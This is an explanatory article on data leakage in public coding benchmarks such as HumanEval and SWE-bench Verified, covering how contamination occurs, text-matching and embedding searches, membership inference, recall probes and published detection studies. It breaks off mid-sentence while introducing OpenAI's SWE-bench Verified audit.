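# Testing whether language models solve public coding benchmarks or remember them: data leakage, prompt variation and repeated runs

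## How public coding benchmarks leak into training data

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems, with an automatic way of marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare language models. A language model learns to continue text, including code, from a very large set of examples called its training data. Much of that data comes from the public internet, and so do most coding benchmarks, so the training data may include benchmark problems and their answers. Researchers call this data leakage, or contamination. When it happens, a model may score highly because it can program, because it remembers the answers, or partly for both reasons.

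### Two benchmark cases

A benchmark case is one item of a benchmark, made up of a problem statement, any code supplied with it, a human-written reference solution, and the tests that grade an answer.

In the simplest benchmark problems, the model writes a single function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 such problems in Python. One problem provides the opening line of a function named `incr_list`, a short description saying to return the list with every element increased by 1, and two examples, one of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The model has to write the rest of the function, which takes only one line: `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

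Bug-fix cases are larger. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its cases from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. On GitHub, a user reports a problem by opening an "issue", and a programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. OpenAI had engineers review part of this collection and in 2024 published 500 of the cases as SWE-bench Verified.

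One of those 500, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Its code checked them against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix, called the gold patch, only replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

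### Hidden tests and the pass rate

Graders run the answer instead of comparing its text with the reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. For `incr_list`, the grading program calls the function on several lists and checks the results. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a bug-fix case needs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and should still pass after it. The model receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix. The tests are called "hidden" because the model isn't given them during the evaluation, but they are on the internet with the rest of the benchmark, so a model may have trained on them.

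The pass rate is the share of cases for which the answer passes every test. Results often carry the label pass@1, for one attempt per case, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate pass@k, evaluators generate n answers to a case, count the c correct ones, compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over the cases, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 20 answers of which 5 are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@3 is about 0.60. The two figures describe the same model, so a pass rate means little without its k.

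Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimated that about 30% of the cases in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. Tests that are too strict can favor models that have seen the original fix. In one SWE-bench Verified case, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A good engineer could fix the bug and still fail the tests, while a model that remembers the original pull request would know what to call the function.

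### Routes into the training data

In an early paper on the subject, *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) describe three sources of leakage: training data that contains the benchmark itself, synthetic training data generated by another model, and choosing between models by their benchmark scores. Their evidence is on HumanEval and on MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems. Bug-fix benchmarks can also leak in ways the paper does not cover.

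The most obvious way a benchmark leaks into training data is through its own repository and copies of it. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval problem statements and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset. Excluding the official repository from a training set would not remove these copies.

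A model may have seen a bug fix in training even if the benchmark itself never leaked. The Django repair was in Django's public history years before it became part of a benchmark, and *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark that also draws on merged pull requests, acknowledges the same exposure. Half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain, who also point to public datasets of GitHub issues and pull requests. Release notes contain some of the same information. In another Django case, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2, while working on this case, reasoned that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes date it to version 4.1.

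Solutions to benchmark problems also spread separately from the benchmarks themselves. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held more than ten repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. This ensured that the problems were new when published, but it could not prevent later copying. Matton and colleagues list question-and-answer forums such as Stack Overflow, another common source of training code, among the likely sources of leaked solutions. Copies can be hard to recognise. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, matched an MBPP solution to a program in The Stack, a large public collection of code. The two were almost identical, but the program in The Stack was commented out, so a tool that compares the structure of working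 code gave it a similarity of zero. Such a match does not have to come from the benchmark, since both programs may derive from an older exercise.

Benchmark problems may also leak without appearing on the web. People evaluate commercial models by sending them these problems, and Matton and colleagues point out that the problems can enter training data if the company annotates samples of real use for later training. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) rules out indirect leakage in its own experiments because they ran only through an API, the interface that lets programs query a model. That conclusion depends on the provider not training on API traffic, so an evaluator has to check the provider's data policy for the product and period in question.

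Synthetic data is the least visible route. A developer has a strong model write thousands of programming exercises with answers, then trains a new model on them. If the strong model has learned HumanEval problems, or the developer seeds it with material that contains them, the exercises will resemble HumanEval. Matton and colleagues compared a HumanEval problem called `longest`, which asks for the longest string in a list, with an entry in the synthetic dataset evol-instruct. The entry rewords the task but keeps the function's name and the rule that the first string wins a tie. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had already reported reworded HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. This kind of leakage can happen without anyone intending it. Overlap can also arise without any copying,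 because the number of short interview-style exercises is limited, as Matton and colleagues concede, and a large enough synthetic dataset will include many of them.

Choosing models by their score on a benchmark can inflate that score even if none of the benchmark's problems enter the training data. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that does best on HumanEval. Part of that version's lead comes from luck or from being better at HumanEval's style of question, and the published score includes that part. Matton and colleagues compare the practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. To look for this effect, they wrote 161 new problems, and several models ranked lower on these than on HumanEval. The new problems are also harder, so a lower score could be due to selection, difficulty or both.

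### Present, reproducible, used, decisive

Arguments about leakage often slide between four statements about a benchmark case. The Django username bug shows how they differ.

| Statement | Term | In the Django case |
|---|---|---|
| The case was in the data | Data leakage | The change from `$` to `\Z` is in a training file |
| The model can reproduce it | Memorisation | Some prompt makes the model write out the gold patch |
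| The model uses it when answering | Recall | Asked to fix the bug, the model draws on the stored patch |
| The score rose because of it | Exposure effect | The model passes more often than it would have without the file |

The presence of a benchmark item in training data does not always raise a model's score. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contamination Means Overestimation?* with two models whose training data is public, LLaMA and StarCoder. They compared test items from that data with altered versions that the models had not seen. There was no statistically significant gain when the training data contained only the problem, only the solution, or both in separate places. When it contained the problem and solution together, scores for writing code rose by 6 to 22 per cent in relative terms. However, these scores measure resemblance to the reference solution, so reciting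 that solution would raise them whether or not the code ran. The size of the gain is therefore less reliable than the finding that matched pairs matter most.

A model can also memorise test data with almost no improvement on the test itself. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early and small language model, on encyclopaedia text mixed with labelled test sentences. In one run, the model was 15 percentage points better at filling in the labels of sentences it had seen than of unseen ones, but under 1 point better at the actual classification task. When the test sentences came early in training, the model instead gained more on the task than its ability to fill in labels would suggest. A model's failure to reproduce a test case is therefore weak evidence that the case had no influence. BERT sorted sentences into categories and wrote no code, so the experiment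 gives little evidence of how often memorisation and task performance differ in this way in a modern coding model.

*Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) describes training the model DeepSeek-Coder further on a quarter of the cases from two coding benchmarks. Afterwards, the model went from failure to success on one leaked case but still wrote incorrect code on another. Both answers had moved closer to the reference solution, though not necessarily by copying it, so leakage had changed the model's answer to the second case without changing its score.

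Recall may also have no effect on a model's score because the problem is easy. The largest model that Chen and colleagues tested passed `incr_list` in about nine attempts out of ten, so perfect recall could have raised its pass rate on that problem by at most about ten percentage points.

### Recall and legitimate knowledge

Models are supposed to gain knowledge from training. A model may have learned from Python's documentation and thousands of unrelated programs that `$` tolerates a final line break. If it fixes the Django bug by applying that rule, it has solved the case, as a programmer who knew the rule would. A model that has stored this particular change to this particular file and reproduces it is recalling the fix instead. Both models submit the same patch, so the patch doesn't show whether the case was solved or recalled. Short fixes are common in SWE-bench Verified. According to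 Brand and Denain, reviewers rated 39% of its cases as less than 15 minutes' work, and those fixes change five lines on average.

Familiarity with a whole project is harder to classify. Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, and a model trained on many copies of Django's code has learned where things are in it. This is useful to someone who wants help with Django, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle a company's private code, which it has never seen. Whether this familiarity is legitimate therefore depends on what the score is meant to show, which an evaluator should write down before testing. The issue text can also contain hints, because users often suggest a fix when they report a bug. Some critics call this a "solution leak", but the model reads the hint during the test, so it is not evidence about the training data.

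In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half the MBPP problems. Its score rose by 17 percentage points on that half and by 9 on the other half, while related benchmarks mostly showed no such gain. The added data did not include the second half, so the model cannot have been recalling those answers from it. The model had become better at MBPP without becoming much better at programming, a result between recall and general skill that the paper calls shallow generalisation. Subject matter alone does not seem to explain the gain, since in a parallel experiment on a reasoning benchmark, training on texts that were only similar to the test items barely changed the score. An evaluator who looks only for copied answers will miss this effect.

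### Two uses of prompt variation

A prompt is the text that a model receives, and evaluators change it for two purposes that call for opposite habits.

Researchers can vary prompts to draw out memorised text. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) counts a piece of training code as memorised if some prompt makes the model generate it exactly. Under that definition, one successful prompt is enough to show memorisation, but no number of failed prompts can rule it out. OpenAI used a similar approach when it had GPT-5 question other models about SWE-bench Verified for 15 turns per case, rewording its requests based on each reply. The output is evidence of memorisation only if it contains details that the prompt did not reveal and that a competent programmer would not have guessed.

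The other purpose is to see whether a score holds when the wording and code change. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewords the issue, renames a project's files and functions, and rearranges or rewrites its code without changing what the program does. A model that can work out the bug should still fix it, but one that relies on familiar names may not. A single case is very weak evidence, because models often pass on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. The test therefore needs to compare pass rates before and after the changes, over many cases and repeated runs.

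An evaluator looking for memorised text can try a hundred prompts and keep the one that worked. But to test whether a score holds up when the prompt changes, the evaluator has to fix the prompt variants in advance, because picking the variant with the largest drop afterwards would produce a drop by chance alone.

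## Checking whether the benchmark was in the training data

To look for data leakage, an evaluator can first compare the dates of the benchmark cases with the model's training cutoff, which is the developer's stated date for the newest material in the training data. If the developer has published the training data, the evaluator can then search it for the cases. If the data is secret, the evaluator has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the cases were in it, which researchers call membership inference. These checks address only whether the cases were in the training data, not how they affected the score.

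### Comparing dates

As with the Django fix, what matters is when the solution became public, not when the benchmark came out. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) tested codegen-multi, an old code model whose training data ends in 2022. The model predicted the code in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-case subset of SWE-bench, much better than code from new projects, even though SWE-bench Lite came out in 2023. Some of the fixes in it date from 2017, well before the training data ends.

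Cutoff dates are also uncertain. Some developers do not publish one, so Wu, He and colleagues (2026) had to assume in *BenchChecker* that these developers stopped collecting data three months before a model's release. A published cutoff may cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and benchmark cases can enter the data later. For example, Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning, a late stage that rewards the model for successful answers. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for this stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data to remove benchmark cases and were reporting a ZebraLogic score. They have since fixed the error.

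New projects can contain old code. Wu and colleagues chose 100 Python and 100 Java projects created after the cutoff as examples of code that their test models had not seen. Their detector wrongly flagged some of these projects as seen, and in about 90% of these errors the project had reused code from before the cutoff. Ramos and colleagues expected this problem and removed from their 2024 collection the projects that overlapped with older ones.

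Leakage is unlikely if a solution first appeared after the model's training cutoff and has no older copies. If it appeared earlier, it may have been in the training data, and the evaluator has to investigate further.

### Searching for copied text

The quickest search is by project. Ramos and colleagues searched The Stack, a public code collection that several models have trained on, for the source projects of five bug benchmarks. They found 80% of the projects behind Defects4J, a widely used set of Java bugs, and between 83% and 92% of those behind SWE-bench Lite, depending on the version of The Stack. A project can be in the data without a particular fix, for example if the collectors copied it before the fix was made, so this lookup shows which cases need a closer search.

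A closer search compares the text itself. It splits each benchmark case and each training file into overlapping sequences of n tokens, called n-grams, and looks for sequences that occur in both. A token is a word, a name or a punctuation mark. Developers use the same idea in decontamination filters, which delete training items that resemble benchmark cases. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words when it built GPT-3, and for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

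One long shared sequence may be only a licence notice, so many searches score the overlap of whole documents instead. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair would take too long on a large corpus. A method called MinHash shortens each set to a small list of numbers, in such a way that similar sets tend to get the same numbers. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups documents whose lists partly agree, and the computer calculates the full similarity only within groups.

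*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) used this method to search StarCoder's public training data for 83 software engineering benchmarks. The search covered 12 million Python files, 20 million Java files and 14 million C and C++ files, and flagged about 6,700 pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 on two-token sequences. Two people judged each pair, a third settled disagreements, and 1,950 pairs were real duplicates. For one Java code-review benchmark, the search flagged 1,330 pairs, and the manual check found no real duplicates among them.

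| Benchmark | Content | Cases | Leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Small Python bugs | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Similar pieces of Java code | 912 | 508 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Python project bugs | 501 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Python project bugs | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 164 | 3 | 1.8% |
| APPS | Contest-style problems | 10,000 | 108 | 1.1% |
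| MBPP | Short Python functions | 974 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Defects4J | Java project bugs | 483 | 2 | 0.4% |

The average leakage rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so QuixBugs, with only 40 cases, accounts for more than half of the Python figure. Without QuixBugs, the Python average is about 2%. The paper gives a rate of 10.8% for APPS, but 108 leaked cases out of 10,000 is 1.1%.

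The QuixBugs matches came from a copy of the benchmark's repository in StarCoder's training data, and a single copy of the search engine Elasticsearch accounted for nearly all the BigCloneBench matches. Many of the APPS matches came from repositories where people store their answers to exercises from the website LeetCode. The rates for HumanEval and MBPP were low partly because StarCoder's developers had removed known copies of both. Evaluators can't assume that another model's data is equally clean.

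Zhou and colleagues also found that StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked APPS problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because people are more likely to post answers to popular exercises, which may also be easier.

Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the largest open corpus when a model's training data is secret. Finding the benchmark there makes leakage plausible, because developers draw on many of the same public sources, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the private dataset doesn't contain it.

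### Searching for the same problem in other words

Text matching fails when somebody has rewritten the solution. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3], 4]` becomes `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The reference solution keeps a stack of items that it still has to process. In Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. In simplified form, the two programs look like this:

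```python
def flatten_list(items):
    out, stack = [], list(items)
    while stack:
        x = stack.pop()
        if isinstance(x, list):
            stack.extend(x)
        else:
            out.append(x)
    return out[::-1]
```

```python
def flatten_nested_list(nested):
    flat = []
    for element in nested:
        if isinstance(element, list):
            flat.extend(flatten_nested_list(element))
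        else:
            flat.append(element)
    return flat
```

The longest sequence the two programs share is `, list):`, which is four tokens long. A filter that looks for 13 words in a row would not match them. The programs contain 66 different two-token sequences between them and share 14, so their Jaccard similarity is 14/66, or about 0.21. The search of StarCoder's data used a threshold of 0.7, so it would have missed this pair as well.

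The second program is a semantic duplicate, a training item that poses the same problem in different words or code. To find such items, researchers use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

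Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. For each benchmark case and each of five training datasets, they took up to 100 of the closest items and asked a language model whether each was a duplicate. This check was necessary because even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates.

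The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers checked the judging model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which one task was a special case of the other. The search also covered only a small part of the pre-training data, so the true rate for Codeforces is probably higher.

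For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues' figure is 100%, far above the 0.4% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies searched different corpora and counted different things. Zhou and colleagues could find only near-copies, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues counted any training item from which a model could learn to solve the case, including more general problems. MBPP contains standard exercises such as flattening a list, so the 100% shows that Olmo 3's training data covered every kind of problem in the benchmark, but it does not show that anyone copied the benchmark.

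Standard decontamination filters remove very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the pairs they had confirmed:

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13 shared words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
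| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

When developers say they "decontaminated" their training data, they usually mean that they removed near-exact copies of benchmark problems. An evaluator should ask which filter they used and on which benchmarks.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates affect scores by running their experiment on half of the MBPP problems, using both exact copies and rewritten versions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

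| Extra training | Trained half | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Exact copies mostly raised scores on the problems they contained. The paper's introduction gives their effect on the other half as 9 points, the figure cited earlier, but its detailed results show only 2. Rewritten versions raised scores about equally on both halves, by 9 and 7 points. If a model was trained on rewritten versions, an evaluator who deletes the leaked cases and scores it on the rest may therefore still get an inflated score.

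The 7-point gain could easily have arisen by chance, however, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Rewritten versions also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, which suggests that the model learned something about short Python problems in general. Olmo 3 had been trained on duplicates of every MBPP problem before the experiment began, so neither half was new to it.

A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and added duplicates at that rate for murder-mystery puzzles that had none in Olmo 3's data. On puzzles outside the training set, the resulting model scored 11 points higher than a model trained without the duplicates, but about half of this gap came from the other model getting worse.

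### Inferring membership from the model's behaviour

When the training data is secret, the usual starting point is that a model predicts text better if it has seen it before. At each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of T tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Both are low when the model finds the text predictable. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide for text that the user supplies.

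Ramos and colleagues applied this measure to files containing the correct fixes from five bug benchmarks, and to files from projects that were new in 2024. For codegen-multi, the NLL on Defects4J was 0.15, which means the model gave each correct token an average probability of about 0.86. On new Java projects the NLL was 5.6 times as high, which means an average probability of about 0.43. The comparison only works within one family of models, because different models split text into tokens differently.

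They also measured 5-gram accuracy. At evenly spaced points through a file, they gave the model the preceding text and checked whether its next five tokens matched the file exactly. Codegen-multi matched 82% of the time on Defects4J. The models averaged 47% on new Java projects and 48% on new Python projects, so nearly half of all five-token sequences are predictable without any memorisation. Evaluators who report 5-gram accuracy therefore need a baseline from new code. The measure can also be too strict. Llama 3.1 once lost a match only because it put a line break inside `__init__(self,`.

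Newer models showed weaker signs of memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the NLL on GitBug-Java, a benchmark designed to limit leakage, was only 1.27 times that on Defects4J. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the much larger training set, which makes a model less likely to memorise any one file. The files may still have been in the training data. The high NLL on new projects may also arise because these projects are less like typical training code than the famous projects in the benchmarks.

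These measures describe whole benchmarks and are much worse at identifying which individual cases leaked. Zhou and colleagues ranked 1,300 cases they had labelled by hand, half of them leaked, by StarCoder's perplexity. Usually only 40% to 50% of the cases with the lowest perplexity were leaked, no better than picking at random. Common code is predictable even if the model never trained on that copy of it, and unusual code can remain hard to predict after the model has trained on it once.

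Bug fixes are especially difficult to check because they are so small. In one SWE-bench Verified case, from the astronomy library Astropy, the fix replaces the number `1` with the variable `right` on a single line. Wu and colleagues report that standard membership scores hardly differed between the faulty and corrected versions, although the same scores often worked well for detecting whether a whole project had been in the training data.

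### Two detectors from 2026

Two recent detectors either combine token probabilities with other evidence or don't use them. Their results use AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen leaked case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| | CGMIA | BenchChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers and their token probabilities | Answers only |
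| Other material | Reference solutions, tests if available, a second model to train | Project history, the training cutoff |
| Suited to | Code-writing benchmarks | Bug-fix benchmarks |
| Main validation | Models deliberately trained on benchmark cases | Models said to have trained on a known public dataset |

*Keep Evaluation Fair* presents CGMIA, a method for predicting whether a model was trained on particular benchmark cases. The evaluator first trains a substitute, called a shadow model, on some of the cases and holds back others. The shadow model then answers the cases in both groups five times each. For each answer, the evaluator records its perplexity, two measures of its similarity to the reference solution, whether it passes the tests, and embeddings of the code. The evaluator uses these records to train a classifier to distinguish answers to trained cases from answers to held-back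 ones. Finally, the evaluator collects the same information from the model under investigation and uses the classifier to classify each case.

In the main experiments, the researchers planted the leak themselves by training four small models on part of eight benchmarks. CGMIA reached an average AUC between 0.89 and 0.95 when the shadow model was of the same kind as the target. With a different kind of shadow model, as is normal for a commercial system, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.87. On StarCoder-3B it was 0.73, even with a matching shadow model. The planted leak was stronger than many real ones because the target models were trained on the same cases several times, whereas a real leak may be one file among millions.

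CGMIA also worked on a real leak, finding over 65% of the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had located in StarCoder's data. Interpreting this figure requires the false alarm rate, which matters most when leakage is rare. On StarCoder-3B, where half of the test cases were leaked, CGMIA found 65% of the leaked cases, and 67% of the cases it flagged were leaked. This implies that it also flagged about 32% of the clean cases. At these rates, on a benchmark of 1,000 cases with 100 leaked, CGMIA would flag 65 leaked cases and about 288 clean ones, so fewer than one in five flagged cases would be leaked.

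BenchChecker first tests whether the model trained on the project, then checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the training cutoff.

For the first part, the detector picks words that occur repeatedly in the project, are rare elsewhere, and are hard to guess from the code before them. One example is the name `enableTypeCheck`, which in one project often appears near `getOptions`. The detector gives the model the code leading up to such a word and counts a hit if the model produces it. Suppose it tries n words and gets k hits. If a model that had never seen the project would guess each word with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits is

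p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n.

With 6 hits in 20 words, p is about 0.01 if P₀ is 0.1, which is good evidence that the model saw the project, but about 0.20 if P₀ is 0.2, which is hardly any evidence. Wu and colleagues found that the best value of P₀ was about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more repetitive. An evaluator therefore has to estimate P₀ on projects that the model cannot have seen.

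In the second part, the detector takes the project as it stood at the training cutoff, finds the function that the fix had changed, and compares the code there with the gold patch. This does not require querying the model. For the Django username bug, the detector would look for the two `\Z` patterns. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the code from the cutoff into the faulty version and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the project still contained an equivalent fix.

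Wu and colleagues validated the method on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, treating all three as trained on The Stack v2, a dataset that runs to September 2023. But Zhou and colleagues date StarCoder and CodeGen2 to May 2023, so these two models cannot have been trained on the full dataset, and their labels are doubtful. The results for StarCoder2, which dates from 2024, are more reliable. On that model, the method's AUC was 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 on Defects4J, while four standard membership scores performed close to chance on SWE-bench Verified.

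When Wu and colleagues applied the method to commercial models, every model they analysed appeared to have been trained on all 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Removing the cases whose fixes were still in the code at each model's cutoff left 132 of the 500 for GPT-4 and 174 for the newer Claude 4. Claude 4 had more cases left because maintainers had more time to rewrite the repaired code before its cutoff, so the detector no longer found the original fix. That fix could still have been in its training data if the developer also trained on older copies of the project.

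Wu and colleagues found such overlooked fixes in The Stack v2 for only about 3% of SWE-bench Verified cases, but private datasets may keep more history. For models that train on full project histories, the researchers advise dropping all cases from any project that the first test detects. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave no cases for any of the commercial models they examined.

### Later training can hide the evidence

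Most of these methods assume that a model trained on a benchmark will still show signs of it when tested. Developers usually train a model further after pre-training, and this can change its answers without removing what it learned. Ramos and colleagues tested only models without this further training, partly because models tuned for conversation may continue a file differently even if they have memorized it.

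In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Han Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions with worked answers. Existing detectors could pick up the leak at first, but most of the signal disappeared after a short period of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they added the leaked questions as the last step in training models that were already good at reasoning, and most detectors then performed close to chance.

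Benchmark questions can also leak during reinforcement learning. Yongding Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors performed close to chance at identifying this leakage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct result, not for predicting a fixed text, so the text need not become more predictable. Their own detector looks for signs that the model has settled on one narrow way of solving a question, and it did considerably better.

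A negative result from membership inference on a finished reasoning model is weak evidence that the benchmark was absent from its training data. If the developer has also released a version from before the later training, the evaluator should test that too, although this cannot reveal benchmark cases that entered during the later training.

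## Asking the model to reproduce benchmark cases

An evaluator can also withhold part of a benchmark case and ask the model to supply it. Such a prompt, called a recall probe, usually requires only ordinary access to the model.

### From weak hints to strong ones

Probes differ in how much of the case they reveal to the model. The Django username bug, whose fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places, illustrates four common levels.

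| Hint | In the Django case | Other ways to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Case number only | `django__django-11099` | Almost none |
| Fragment of the problem | The number and a few words about line breaks | Guessing the fix that the words suggest |
| Code up to the edited line | The file as far as the faulty pattern | Continuing the code in the usual way |
| Issue text without the repository | The whole bug report | Working out the fix, or knowing Django's files |

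Reproducing a fix from a weak hint, such as a case number, is stronger evidence of memorisation than reproducing it from a more detailed hint. But failure with a weak hint tells us less, because the model may have memorised the fix without linking it to the case number.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces, from general to specific. They first gave the model the case number and a few pieces, then added more pieces each round. Human judges looked for details in its replies that the prompt had not yet revealed. For every model tested, they found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of cases, and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. The categories of evidence include naming the right file or function, which a model can sometimes guess. The paper describes no comparison with fresh tasks for this probe, so it is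 unclear how much of the 65% is guesswork.

Base models, which have had only pre-training, sometimes recite benchmark cases that nobody asked for. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one new problem, and made them keep writing after they answered it. A case counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete problem and reference solution, and neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, compared with 74% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Hy3-preview-Base. In one run, ERNIE solved problem 66 and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original misspelling `examble`. A misspelling like this is good evidence of memorization because solving the problem doesn't require it.

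### Guided and general instructions

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, an early study of recall, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave a model the beginning of a dataset item and asked it to write the rest, using two prompt templates. The "guided" instruction names the dataset and the part the item comes from, such as the test set, and asks for the exact text. The "general" instruction asks only for a suitable continuation. If the model has memorised the item, naming the dataset should help it reproduce the text.

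One of their examples comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The prompt describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset exactly. With the general instruction, it wrote a longer paraphrase.

Golchin and Surdeanu took ten items from each part of seven datasets and tried two ways of detecting leakage. The first tested whether the guided replies overlapped significantly more with the original text than the general replies did. In the second, GPT-4 compared only the guided replies with the original text, and one exact match or two near-exact matches counted as leakage. The table gives the number of dataset parts, out of 14, on which each method agreed with human judges.

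| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided against general, word overlap | 13 | 7 |
| Guided against general, similarity of meaning | 11 | 9 |
| Guided only, GPT-4 looks for matches | 14 | 13 |

Comparing the two templates worked less well than looking for close matches. However, the human judges applied the same rule about exact and near-exact matches to the model's replies, which favors the matching method. The scores show that GPT-4 could recognise a match, not that the method correctly identified what was in the training data. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the method can identify training data. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had not previously reproduced, and it then reproduced at least one item from each exactly.

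The templates also differ in more than the dataset's name, since only the guided one includes an instruction to match the original exactly. In the WNLI example, the expected answer is the last sentence of the prompt with "It" replaced by "The cat". WNLI pairs follow this pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern could produce the answer without having seen the item. Golchin and Surdeanu did not test coding benchmarks. An evaluator who adapts their method to code should keep the two templates identical except for the benchmark's name and the case number.

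### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Part of the reason was an automated search for memorised cases in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each case, the search worked as follows:

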